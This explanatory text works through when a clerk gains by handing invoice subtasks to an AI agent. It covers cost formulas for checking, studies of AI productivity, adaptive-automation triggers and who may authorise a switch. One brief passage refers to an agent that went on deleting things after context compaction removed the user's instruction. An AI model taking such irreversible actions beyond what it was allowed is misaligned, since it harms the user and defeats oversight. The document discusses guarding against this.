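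Mistakes in collecting documents are easy to correct, but they can cause trouble later. If the agent fails to find a delivery note, the result is a false mismatch, then an unnecessary investigation and perhaps an awkward letter. The clerk can check for missing documents by comparing the number of documents with the number of orders before anyone starts matching.

A subtask with mixed ratings often contains two different pieces of work. Investigating a mismatch involves finding the evidence, which the agent can do from the files, and judging which explanation fits, which may depend on something the clerk knows that isn't in the files. Writing to suppliers is even easier to divide. The agent can draft the letter about the 20 missing boxes, and the clerk can correct it with little effort until somebody sends it.

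## Calculating whether handing over a subtask pays

Investigating mismatches is one of the hardest of the six invoice subtasks to assign. Suppose a difficult mismatch takes the clerk an hour. Whether handing it over saves time depends on how often the agent gets it right, how long the clerk spends instructing the agent and checking its answer, how many wrong answers the check catches, and how much trouble the missed ones cause.

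### The expected cost of one handover

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Minutes to do the subtask oneself | 60 |
| I | Minutes to instruct the agent | 5 |
| C | Minutes to check the result | 10 |
| s | Chance that the result is acceptable | 0.8 |
| d | Chance that the check catches a bad result | 0.9 |
| L | Minutes lost to an uncaught error | 300 |

The clerk spends I and C every time. The result is bad with probability 1 − s. If the check catches it, the clerk does the subtask by hand, which takes H. If the check misses it, the error goes into the accounts and somebody later spends L putting it right. The average cost over many handovers is therefore:

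I + C + (1 − s)[dH + (1 − d)L]

Handing over the subtask saves time if this total is less than H. In the example, it is 5 + 10 + 0.2 × (54 + 30), or 31.8 minutes, so the clerk saves about 28 minutes on each mismatch.

Now suppose the clerk is in a hurry and catches only half the bad results. The expected time rises to 51 minutes, still slightly less than doing the work by hand. If an uncaught error also takes 1,200 minutes to put right, perhaps because the company has already paid the supplier and closed the month, the expected time is 141 minutes, more than twice as long as doing the work by hand, even though the agent is as good as before. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) notes that the overhead of monitoring an AI on high-stakes tasks can make a person the cheaper choice.

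The same formula gives the success rate an agent needs before handing over breaks even.

| Bad results the check catches | Cost of an uncaught error | Expected cost when s = 0.8 | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 min | 31.8 min | 46% |
| 50% | 300 min | 51 min | 75% |
| 90% | 1,200 min | 49.8 min | 74% |
| 50% | 1,200 min | 141 min | 93% |

An agent that fails more than half the time is still worth using if checking is good and errors take little time to fix. In the last row, switching to an agent that is right 90 percent of the time would only lower the time required to 78 minutes, while catching 90 percent of the current agent's errors would lower it to 49.8 minutes.

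The formula assumes that the agent gets one attempt, that the clerk never rejects a good result, and that the clerk starts from scratch after rejecting a bad one. It also assumes that the clerk makes no mistakes in their own work, which favors doing the work by hand. Suppose 5 percent of the clerk's own explanations were wrong and nobody noticed. If each error counts as 1,200 minutes, doing the work by hand would come to 120 minutes. The handover in the last row would come to 147, because the clerk would make mistakes at the same rate when redoing the agent's work. Handing over would still be worse, but by 27 minutes instead of 81.

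This calculation includes only people's time, not the price of running the agent. The time saved and the time spent may also belong to different people. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Agents made coding more productive, but colleagues then took longer to review the code and sent a larger share of it back for revision. A developer who counted only their own hours would overestimate the gain.

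### How long to check

The table treats C and d as separate, but a longer check catches more. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which every extra minute has the same chance of turning up an error that is still hidden. After C minutes, the chance of having found it is:

d = 1 − e^(−C/κ)

Here κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If ten minutes of checking catches 90 percent of errors, κ is about 4.3 minutes. The clerk should stop when another minute of checking would prevent less than a minute of expected trouble. In the notation used here, that happens at:

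C = κ × ln((1 − s)(L − H) / κ)

When an uncaught error wastes 300 minutes, this gives a checking time of 10.4 minutes, so the clerk's ten minutes were about right. When an uncaught error wastes 1,200 minutes, it gives 17 minutes. The longer check catches 98 percent of errors and lowers the expected time from 49.8 minutes to 38.5.

Suppose instead that the clerk believes the agent is wrong 2 percent of the time, when it is really wrong 20 percent. The formula then gives only seven minutes. The clerk appears to save ten minutes per mismatch, but catches only 81 percent of the errors, and the expected loss rises to 67.6 minutes. The clerk would have lost less by not using the agent at all. Lijo shows that the opposite mistake, trusting the agent ten times too little, leads to a much smaller loss.

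A better agent may not produce more accurate accounts. Someone who follows this rule checks less as the agent improves, which offsets the improvement, so the proportion of results still wrong after checking stays the same. Accuracy improves only once the agent is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile. With κ at 4.3 minutes and errors costing 1,200, that point comes at about one error in 260 results.

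Lijo tested part of the model by having one Claude model check short financial briefs drafted by another. The reviewer could look up any of nine figures in the companies' filings. When told correctly that 30 percent of the drafts contained an error, it let no errors through. When told 3 percent, it looked up about seven fewer figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5 percent of the briefs. It corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error, so it missed errors because it skipped lookups.

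The direction of the effect fits the model, but the model predicts gradual changes in checking, and the reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing. The experiment had no human participants, and people also tend to check less over time.

### The cost model in GDPval

*GDPval*, an OpenAI paper by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), tests AI models on real work from 44 occupations and uses a similar calculation to estimate how much time they would save an expert. On 220 of the tasks, the expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's version. GPT-5, one of the best models of the time, produced its version in about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred it to a human expert's 39 percent of the time. If the expert reviews every version and redoes the other 61 percent from scratch, a task takes an average of 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about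 360 minutes. That makes the work 1.12 times faster, whereas counting only the model's running time would make it 90 times faster. With the weaker GPT-4o, the expert would have been slower than without AI.

This is the formula above with d set to 1, meaning that reviewers catch every mistake and L drops out. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the losses from catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Experts put about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing results in this category, or nearly 2 percent of all its results. If reviewers missed half of these mistakes, the 44 minutes saved per task would disappear once each missed mistake caused a loss equal to more than about 87 hours of work.

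The time someone spends writing detailed instructions is also left out. The experts' requests were precise and contained all the necessary context, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut them to 42 percent of their length.

In another respect the estimate is too harsh, because a result can lose to an expert's and still be usable. Other experts most often rated GPT-5's losing results acceptable but subpar, and rated about 29 percent of them bad or catastrophic. If only those needed redoing, the success rate would be about 82 percent and the work would go roughly 2.2 times faster.

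Lijo puts the true figure between 1.12 and 3.56. The upper limit applies even to a model that never fails, because the expert still spends 109 minutes reviewing. Newer models succeed more often than GPT-5, but only faster review would raise this limit.

Patwardhan and colleagues also considered letting the model retry after a failure, which raised GPT-5's speed-up to 1.39 but made GPT-4o's result much worse. Each retry requires another review but may avoid the manual work. On these figures, retrying saves time only if the model succeeds on more than about 28 percent of attempts. If the reviewer sometimes misses errors, each retry also adds a chance of accepting a bad result.

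### What success rates leave out

An accurate average success rate can still be misleading for a particular subtask. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's researchers use agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents finished without human help an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

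In the clerk's example, if the check catches 90 percent of errors and each missed error takes 300 minutes, the average success rate of 46 percent gives an expected time of 60.4 minutes, so it makes almost no difference who does the work. But the expected time is 33 minutes for work with a 79 percent success rate and 78 minutes for work with a 25 percent rate. A company that relied on the average would miss a large saving on the first kind of work and a loss on the second.

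OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents between March and October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) notes that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. The same caution applies to the 79 percent, which describes only the monitoring work that researchers chose to hand over, since the work they kept may be harder.

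"Without human help" also doesn't mean quite the same as s. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which covers an earlier OpenAI report, says that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. If a five-minute correction can rescue a failing task, failure takes up far less human time than H, and the formula makes delegation look worse than it is.

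A company that measures s by testing the agent on last year's invoices may need hundreds of them. If the agent gets 20 out of 20 right, its true error rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 invoices with no errors.

### Misjudging the time saved

People who use AI every day are often wrong about whether it saves them time. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers thought AI had made them faster, and Lijo puts the gap between their estimate and the measured result at about 40 percentage points.

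METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals include zero. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider these figures unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time, and METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger.

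The 2025 slowdown is therefore poor evidence about agents in late 2026. The developers also misjudged their own speed, which is a more lasting reason for caution. In METR's May survey (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work, perhaps because they knew that developers had misjudged their speed before.

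METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem of withheld tasks by assigning everyone the same task, which was to make a training script run faster. People using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it doesn't show how much time AI saves compared with working unaided. But it suggests that a company's estimate of s or C can go out of date when the next model is released.

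Even a well-run trial doesn't show which subtasks to hand over. Developers did each task only once, with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that the 2025 data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3 to 82 percent of the tasks.

Developers seem to have some sense of which tasks suit AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis posted on a forum, estimates a speed-up of 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6 percent overall. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that people are better at ranking tasks by how much AI will help than at estimating how many minutes it will save.

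A company that can't estimate s and d separately can compare finished work done with and without the agent. It times how long similar mismatches take each way, has someone audit both sets without knowing which is which, and divides the minutes saved per mismatch by the extra errors per mismatch. Lijo calls the result the break-even defect cost. If the agent saves 18 minutes per mismatch and lets through three extra errors per hundred mismatches, it is worth using as long as an error does less harm than losing 600 minutes of work.

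This measure gives a much less favourable result for an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. Consultants who used GPT-4 and had some training in prompting finished a task chosen to be unsuitable for AI in 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 minutes for those without AI. But only 60 percent of them got it right, compared with 84.5 percent of those without AI. Using the AI was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes to put right, and few wrong answers given to a client can be fixed that quickly.

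### Choosing case by case

Besides doing a subtask oneself or handing it over and checking the result, one can hand it over and skip the check, which takes an expected time of I + (1 − s)L. In the first example this comes to 65 minutes, so the check is worth doing. With an agent that is right 99 percent of the time, it comes to 8 minutes, and a ten-minute check would take more time than it saves.

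*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, covers 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compares each combination of person and AI with whichever did better alone. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two but better than people alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

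These experiments predate today's agents, and most newer trials, including METR's, can't show whether the result still holds because they have no AI-only group. Lijo ran such a comparison, but with two AI models. Having a cheap model write drafts and a reviewer check them cost 2.2 times as much as using a stronger model alone and took 3.2 times as long. No errors got through in either arrangement, so the review added nothing.

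A person and a model together can outperform either alone if each gets the cases it handles better. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) describes one way to arrange this, called learning to defer. It trains a model to answer some cases and pass the others to a person, using data on that person's accuracy. Each case should go to whichever has the lower expected loss, so the model should keep some difficult cases. For example, if the model has a 60 percent chance of being right and the person has a 50 percent chance, the model should keep the case, provided their errors are equally serious.

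The rule can make even the worst handover in the earlier table worthwhile. In that case, the clerk catches half the errors and each uncaught error loses 1,200 minutes. Suppose that 70 of every 100 mismatches are fully explained in the files, and the agent gets 95 percent of these right. The other 30 depend on a phone call that nobody recorded, and the agent gets 45 percent of those right. Its overall success rate is still 80 percent.

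| Who investigates | Average cost per mismatch |
|---|---|
| Clerk does all 100 | 60 min |
| Agent does all 100 | 141 min |
| Agent does the 70 with full files, clerk does the 30 with phone calls | 50.6 min |

The saving depends on sorting the cases correctly. If three of the 30 phone-call cases go to the agent by mistake, the average rises to 59.6 minutes and almost all of the saving is lost. If the clerk keeps three of the easy cases by mistake, the average rises by less than half a minute. In this example, the clerk should therefore keep any case that could be of either kind.

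People are not always good at judging which subtasks to hand over. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener et al., 2022), people and an AI classified images, and the AI did better than the people when each worked alone. Results improved further when the AI could pass images to people, even people who were not very good at the task, but people gained nothing from being able to pass images to the AI. They were willing to use the AI and tried to follow a sensible strategy, but they couldn't tell which images they were likely to get wrong, so they kept some they should have passed on.

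This is a reason to let the agent do the sorting if it has good information about its own accuracy. But the clerk's case differs from classifying images, because an agent with no record of the phone call may be confident in a wrong explanation. The clerk only has to remember that the supplier rang, not judge their own ability. A note of the call in the shared log would let either of them sort the case correctly.

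## Triggers for changing who does a subtask

A division of work that suits the invoice job in March may be wrong by April. A large supplier may change the layout of its invoices, causing the agent to misread quantities, or the clerk may come back from leave to 60 unread explanations of mismatches. A person or a program then has to notice the change, and needs a trigger for moving a subtask between the agent and the clerk.

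### How a trigger works

A trigger is part of a loop. For the agent that matches invoice lines, the loop might look like this:

1. Measure: each afternoon the clerk repeats 20 of the agent's matches by hand.
2. Estimate: the share of wrong matches among the 20 gives a rough figure for the agent's current error rate.
3. Compare: the clerk checks this figure against a threshold that the company has set.
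4. Switch: if the figure reaches the threshold, the clerk takes line matching back.
5. Hold: the clerk keeps the subtask for a minimum time before the loop can return it to the agent.

The estimate is a weak point here because 20 matches is a small sample. Suppose the agent normally gets 5 percent of its matches wrong, and the company wants to detect a rise to 20 percent.

| Errors in 20 that trigger the switch | Chance of a false alarm (true rate still 5%) | Chance of catching a rise to 20% |
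|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 93% |
| 3 | 8% | 79% |
| 4 | 2% | 59% |

If the threshold is two errors, the clerk will take work away from an agent that is performing normally about one day in four. If the threshold is four, the clerk will miss a fourfold rise in errors on two days out of five. A larger sample makes both mistakes less frequent but takes longer to check.

A designer also has to decide what ends the new arrangement. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) notes that researchers have mostly discussed when to switch automation on and paid less attention to how long it should stay on and what should switch it off. Both questions matter because autopilots that disengaged when the crew did not expect it have contributed to aviation accidents.

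### Five classes of trigger

Feigh and colleagues sort triggers into five classes by what they respond to. The speeds in the table are rough judgements.

| Class | What it senses | Speed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | A request, a drop in performance, or signs of strain in the brain or heart | Seconds for body signals; slower for performance | Busy people don't ask, and body signals are noisy |
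| System | The state or mode of the machine | Almost immediate | Ignores how the person is coping |
| Environment | Conditions and events outside the system | Immediate, if a sensor covers them | Misses what nobody foresaw |
| Task or mission | The step or phase the work has reached | Immediate if steps are logged | Mistakes which step the person is on |
| Time or place | The clock or a location | Known in advance | Fires whether or not anyone needs help |

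The three kinds of operator signal have different weaknesses. Overloaded people may be too busy to make a request, as Rouse warned. A performance measure needs no request, but it can't trigger a change until the person has started doing worse. Body signals could in principle give earlier warning, but they also change when someone speaks, moves or gets upset, and a system has to be tuned to each individual. O'Hara and Higgins expected nuclear plants to keep to operator requests in the near term.

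System triggers are simpler. A car can adjust the sensitivity of its steering according to its speed. In General Electric's design for an advanced boiling water reactor, the control system can run normal operations automatically, but it returns the plant to manual control when it detects an abnormal condition, such as an emergency shutdown. This trigger is quick and easy to understand, but it gives operators more work when they are already busy.

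An environment trigger might turn on a military aircraft's defences when its sensors detect an enemy radar. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) point out in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* that such triggers work only if designers anticipated the event, and that they don't account for how well the person is doing.

A system that uses task triggers must determine which task the person is doing, preferably without constantly asking. Feigh and colleagues describe a program for roof designers that inferred the task from the objects a designer selected in its menus and adjusted its criticism accordingly. A trigger based on location might fire when an aircraft is ten miles from the start of its descent. Researchers see limited use for triggers based on time alone, although scheduled returns to manual work have other benefits.

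Designers can also combine classes of trigger, so that one makes up for the weakness of another. In an experiment by Li and colleagues (2013), which O'Hara and Higgins summarise, students steered a simulated robot arm. They generally had lower workload and performed better when either the student or a drop in performance could change the automation than with fixed automation or with either trigger alone.

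### Preventing rapid switching

Suppose the clerk normally writes the letters to suppliers, but the agent takes over the drafting whenever more than 20 letters are waiting. Over eight hours the number waiting is 18, 21, 19, 22, 20, 23, 19 and 21. The drafting switches between them seven times, although the number waiting has hardly changed. If each switch takes five minutes, because one has to tell the other what it has already agreed with each supplier, the clerk loses 35 minutes.

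Two thresholds solve this. If the agent takes over above 24 letters and the clerk takes the drafting back below 16, there are no switches that day. Engineers call this gap hysteresis, and a thermostat uses it to stop a boiler from turning on and off every few seconds. The air traffic experiment by Kaber and colleagues also had such a gap. O'Hara and Higgins suggest that designers could also learn from control rooms, which have long dealt with "chattering" alarms that start and stop as a reading drifts across its limit.

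The gap won't help with a brief but large jump, such as 30 letters that arrive at ten o'clock and turn out to be duplicates. Taylor and colleagues (2013) recommended a slight delay before any switch, to make sure the new condition lasts. A minimum holding time after the switch keeps the new arrangement in place long enough to make up for the time spent switching. If handing the drafting over and back takes ten minutes in total and the agent saves four minutes per letter, the arrangement has to last for at least three letters.

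Research gives little guidance on how long the hold should be. O'Hara and Higgins found several warnings that rapid changes disrupt people, but no recommended minimum. Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, describe two small experiments in which a tracking task (keeping a marker on target) alternated between person and computer on a fixed cycle of 15, 30 or 60 seconds. The six pilots in one experiment and the nine participants in the other tracked best on the 15-second cycle, though the nine also rated it the most demanding. These figures are of little use in an office, because someone can resume tracking at a glance, but a clerk who takes back a half-finished investigation has to read it first.

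A threshold also needs a sensible baseline. An early system that responded to brain signals switched who did the task whenever its index of engagement rose from one reading to the next, even if the person was still much less engaged than usual. A later version compared each reading with the person's average.

Holding times need an exception for danger. If the agent starts paying the wrong suppliers two minutes after taking over, nobody should have to wait for the hold to expire.

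### Testing whether the timing helps

An adaptive system might improve someone's work because the help comes at the right time, or simply because the person gets help. Comparing the system with unaided work can't distinguish these explanations. A better comparison is with static automation, which is on regardless of the person's state. An even better one is with a group that gets the same amount of help at times unrelated to their needs.

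Parasuraman and colleagues compared adaptive automation with static automation. Sixteen young adults ran simulated five-minute scouting missions in which they identified targets seen from a drone, dealt with a ground robot whenever it stopped, answered radio calls and pressed a key if an icon moved on a map. In some missions they did all four tasks themselves. In the static condition, software took over target identification halfway through. In the adaptive condition, it took over at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the four icon moves so far.

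| Measure | By hand | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The differences between static and adaptive automation were statistically significant for icon moves and workload, but not for the questions. Adaptive automation did about 35 percent better than static on icon moves, although the paper reports a gain of 54 percent in one place and 34 percent in another.

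Adapting is unlikely to explain most of this gain. In 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, participants noticed so few icon moves that the software came on at the same moment as in the static condition. Participants therefore got almost identical help in both conditions, and excluding those whose help differed did not change the results. It isn't clear what does explain most of the gain. The software also never switched off before the end of a mission, so the experiment tested handing the subtask to the software but not handing it back.

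Calhoun, Ward and Ruff (2011), also using simulated drones, combined performance on several tasks into one score. They increased the automation when the score fell below one threshold and reduced it when the score rose above another. According to O'Hara and Higgins, participants analysed images better with this adaptive automation than with static automation, and found the work less demanding. Results on the other tasks were similar, though not all were significant. In a 2012 follow-up, Calhoun and colleagues found that participants were faster and more accurate with adaptive automation, but the differences in rated workload and situation awareness were no longer significant. These results are more encouraging, but a comparison with static automation doesn't rule out that people in the adaptive condition got more help overall.

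Prinzel and colleagues dealt with that problem by randomly assigning 36 people to three groups, all of which did a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic. In the adaptive group, the switches depended on an engagement index, which rises as a person's fast beta brain waves increase relative to the slower alpha and theta waves. The computer took over the tracking when the index was high and returned it when the index was low. Each person in the second group got the same sequence of switches as someone in the adaptive group, and the third group got a random sequence. The adaptive group made smaller tracking errors and reported lower workload than either of the others. Since the second group had the same amount of help and number of switches, the timing must have made the difference. This is good evidence that timing can matter, but only for a task that people can drop and resume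 instantly.

A better-known result is much weaker evidence for adapting. Wilson and Russell (2007) measured brain, heart and eye activity while people controlled four simulated drones and chose targets to bomb. When the signals indicated overload, the system slowed the drones down and made messages about their condition easier to reach. Performance improved by 50 percent, but only compared with people who had no help, and slower drones would probably have helped at any time. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, a study of air traffic control, found better performance with brain-triggered automation on than with it off, so it also doesn't show whether the timing of the help mattered.

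Body signals can also increase errors if they trigger the wrong kind of reallocation. In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu tested heart rate and performance as triggers, each with complete and partial reallocation of the work. Heart rate combined with partial reallocation led to nearly 114 percent more errors than the other combinations, which did not differ significantly from each other. In a second experiment, Lagu found no strong evidence that the level of automation settled within 30 minutes.

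Studies in this field often lack a suitable comparison. O'Hara and Higgins describe about 25 studies that changed the automation during normal work or tested a signal that could trigger a change. Only about ten compared adaptive automation with help that was constant or unrelated to the person's needs. O'Hara and Higgins warn that the designs of four others can't separate the effect of adapting from other effects. In one of these, a driving study, the adaptive system warned drivers when they drifted out of lane, while the comparison system only showed their position on a display, so the warning itself could explain the result. Four more studies changed the automation on a fixed schedule, and three measured possible signals without changing the automation. Most participants in this research were students working on simplified simulators.

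Even the studies that compare adaptive with static automation disagree. Cosenzo and colleagues (2010) triggered automation based on the number of targets on the screen. When that number rose, people's detection of threats suffered less with adaptive automation than with static automation, but no less than when they worked entirely by hand. In a follow-up, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011) found that switching itself hurt performance when people were busy, which is when a workload trigger fires. An experiment by Taylor and colleagues offers a partial explanation. Adaptive automation did better than static automation when it helped with whatever was making the work hard, but sometimes added to the workload when it helped with something else. Similarly, a clerk who is behind on phone calls gains little from an agent that starts matching lines faster.

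### Triggers for AI agents

Many triggers are easier to build in an office than in a cockpit because software logs most of what an agent does. They don't require sensors or guesses about anyone's state of mind. The thresholds below are examples for the invoice job.

| Trigger | Class | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing review queue | Operator | More than 25 results await the clerk | The agent starts no new cases |
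| Falling catch rate | Operator | The clerk misses two of ten errors planted as a test | The agent gets fewer cases, and the clerk checks each for longer |
| Failed tests | System | An entry fails an automatic check twice | The clerk takes that case |
| Long session | System | The agent's working text is nearly full | The agent stops until someone restates its limits |
| New terms | Environment | A supplier sends a new price list | The clerk checks the next ten matches |
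| Ambiguous instruction | Task | Two readings would lead to different actions | The agent asks |
| Spending limit | Task | The next step would take the day's total above £500 | The agent asks |
| Irreversible action | Task | The next step sends, pays or deletes | The agent asks |
| Month end | Time | Two days before the accounts close | The clerk approves every entry |

Two of these triggers would have helped Summer Yue. A trigger on irreversible actions would have stopped the agent before the first deletion, and a trigger on session length could have stopped it before compaction removed her instruction. Both would have had to run in the software around the agent, because compaction can also remove a trigger written only in the agent's instructions.

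The agent's own output may overload the clerk. If the company responds to a long review queue by handing over more investigations, the agent produces more explanations to review and the queue grows. The older research could therefore mislead a manager, because in a cockpit an overloaded pilot is a reason to automate more. Some of the researchers on the brain-wave study had deliberately reversed their loop in a 1997 experiment, so that signs of strain no longer brought help, and people tracked less accurately. A company could build the same reversed loop by accident. Before choosing a response to overload, it should find out which subtask is causing it.

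Several triggers may also fire for the same case. Miller, Miller and Calhoun (2014) compared a performance score that counted all tasks equally with one that weighted them by priority and frequency. Performance was about the same, but participants found the changes less disruptive with the weighted score. A company using an agent could give a failed payment check more weight than a misspelt supplier name.

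### When an agent should ask

Three of the triggers in the table make the agent ask a question, which interrupts someone. Eric Horvitz studied when asking is worth the interruption in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program can take the next step. His example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and could add meetings to the calendar. It estimated how likely the user was to want this, then chose whether to do nothing, ask or go ahead.

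A simple rule follows from the same reasoning. Let p be the chance that the agent's next action is wrong, L the minutes lost if it is, and q the minutes that a question costs the person, including the time to get back to what they were doing. If the agent goes ahead, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks and gets a correct answer, the cost is q. It should therefore ask when:

p × L > q

Equivalently, the agent should ask when p is greater than q / L. If a question takes four minutes and a wrong action wastes 60, the agent should ask when the chance of a mistake is above about 6.7 percent. The threshold depends heavily on the action.

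| Wrong action | Minutes lost (L) | Ask if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| Filing a document in the wrong folder | 5 | 80% |
| Putting the wrong amount in a draft letter | 20 | 20% |
| Sending an unjustified complaint to a supplier | 60 | 6.7% |
| Paying the wrong amount | 1,200 | 0.3% |

An agent that asks about everything above 5 percent would pester the clerk about folders and still make payments it should have queried.

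The rule assumes that the clerk always gives the right answer. If the clerk spots only half of the agent's mistakes when asked, asking prevents only half of the loss, and the threshold for the complaint doubles to 13.3 percent. The agent should then ask less often, so the company needs some other protection against mistakes in a letter that might offend a supplier, such as an automatic check of the letter against the delivery note.

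The time a question takes isn't fixed either. Suppose the agent saves up ten questions, and the first takes four minutes but each of the rest only one. The average falls to 1.3 minutes, so it becomes worth asking about complaints with more than a 2.2 percent chance of being wrong. Timing also matters. Feigh and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey, whose models predicted how interruptible people were with 78 percent accuracy, judged against people's own reports. An agent could hold a question about a folder until the clerk finishes a phone call, if nothing else depends on the answer.

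The hardest quantity to estimate is p, because the agent must recognise when it might be wrong. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) removed details from the bug reports in a standard coding test and let agents question a simulated user. Agents did considerably better when they obtained the missing details, but they struggled to tell incomplete reports from complete ones. An agent with this weakness needs a person or a program to signal when it should ask.

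A model that can solve a problem when given all the facts may not choose the right question when one is missing. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) showed this by giving models problems that each lacked one fact and having them pick the question that would supply it. The best models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40 to 50 percent of the time on logic and planning problems.

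Both tests used models that are now well out of date, and newer agents do stop to ask. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it. But a count of questions doesn't show how often the agent went ahead when it should have asked.

A company can measure this on its own work by having the agent state its confidence in each explanation of last year's mismatches, grouping the explanations by confidence, and checking what percentage of each group was wrong. If the agent puts the chance of error at 3 percent for a group in which 20 percent are wrong, it will go ahead without asking when a mistake would waste 60 minutes. Each of those actions wastes 12 minutes on average, when a question would have taken four. The company can use the measured 20 percent in the rule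 instead. For payments, even careful measurement of p is unlikely to be precise enough to show that it is below 0.3 percent, so the agent should ask every time.

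## Who has the authority to make the switch

A trigger determines when a subtask should change hands, but not who may authorise the change. Suppose a company wants the agent to take over drafting letters to suppliers whenever more than 24 are waiting, and there are now 25. The clerk could order the switch, the software could make it alone, or the company could choose one of two compromises in between.

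### Four ways to authorise a switch

| Arrangement | What happens when 25 letters are waiting | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The person commands | The clerk notices the pile and tells the agent to start drafting | The clerk has to notice and decide while busy |
| The system proposes and the person consents | A message offers to pass the drafting to the agent, and nothing changes until the clerk accepts | The clerk has to deal with an interruption |
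| The system acts unless vetoed | A message gives the clerk ten minutes to refuse | Silence may only mean that the clerk is out |
| The system acts alone | The agent starts drafting | The clerk may not realise what has changed |

The first arrangement is adaptable automation and the other three are adaptive, even when the clerk has to consent.

The authority to switch a subtask between an agent and a person is separate from the authority to do the subtask. For example, an agent may need permission for every payment, while the software around it can return a difficult investigation to a clerk without anyone's approval.

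Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, point out that adjusting the automation is one more task for pilots who are already overtaxed. If the software makes the switch itself, a busy clerk avoids that task but may not realize the switch has happened and may, for example, phone a supplier about a letter that the agent is already rewriting.

A veto period takes none of the clerk's time when the switch is a good one, but it offers less protection than it seems to. If the clerk reads the message in time on six days out of ten, and recognises nine out of ten bad switches when he or she does, the veto stops only 54 percent of bad switches. The countdown could start when the clerk opens the message, but then no switch could happen while the clerk was out, just as if the system required consent.

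### The effort of controlling the switch

In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues measured how much it burdens people to control the switch themselves. Students did three flight-like tasks at once. They kept a moving circle on a target with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at the right level by turning pumps on and off, and watched four gauges for faults that the automation had missed. Only the joystick task could switch between manual and automatic.

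In the first experiment, an engagement index calculated from participants' own brain signals switched this task for half of them. In the second, half could press the space bar to automate the task for ten seconds whenever they liked. The other half in each experiment received a copy of another participant's switches, which they could not influence. Each experiment had 36 people in the final analysis.

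| What controlled the switches | Workload rating, out of 100 | Error on the fuel task |
|---|---|---|
| Own brain signals | 58.6 | 159.8 |
| Copy of the brain-signal switches | 63.3 | 146.3 |
| Own space bar | 73.5 | 182.8 |
| Copy of the space-bar switches | 60.5 | 127.7 |

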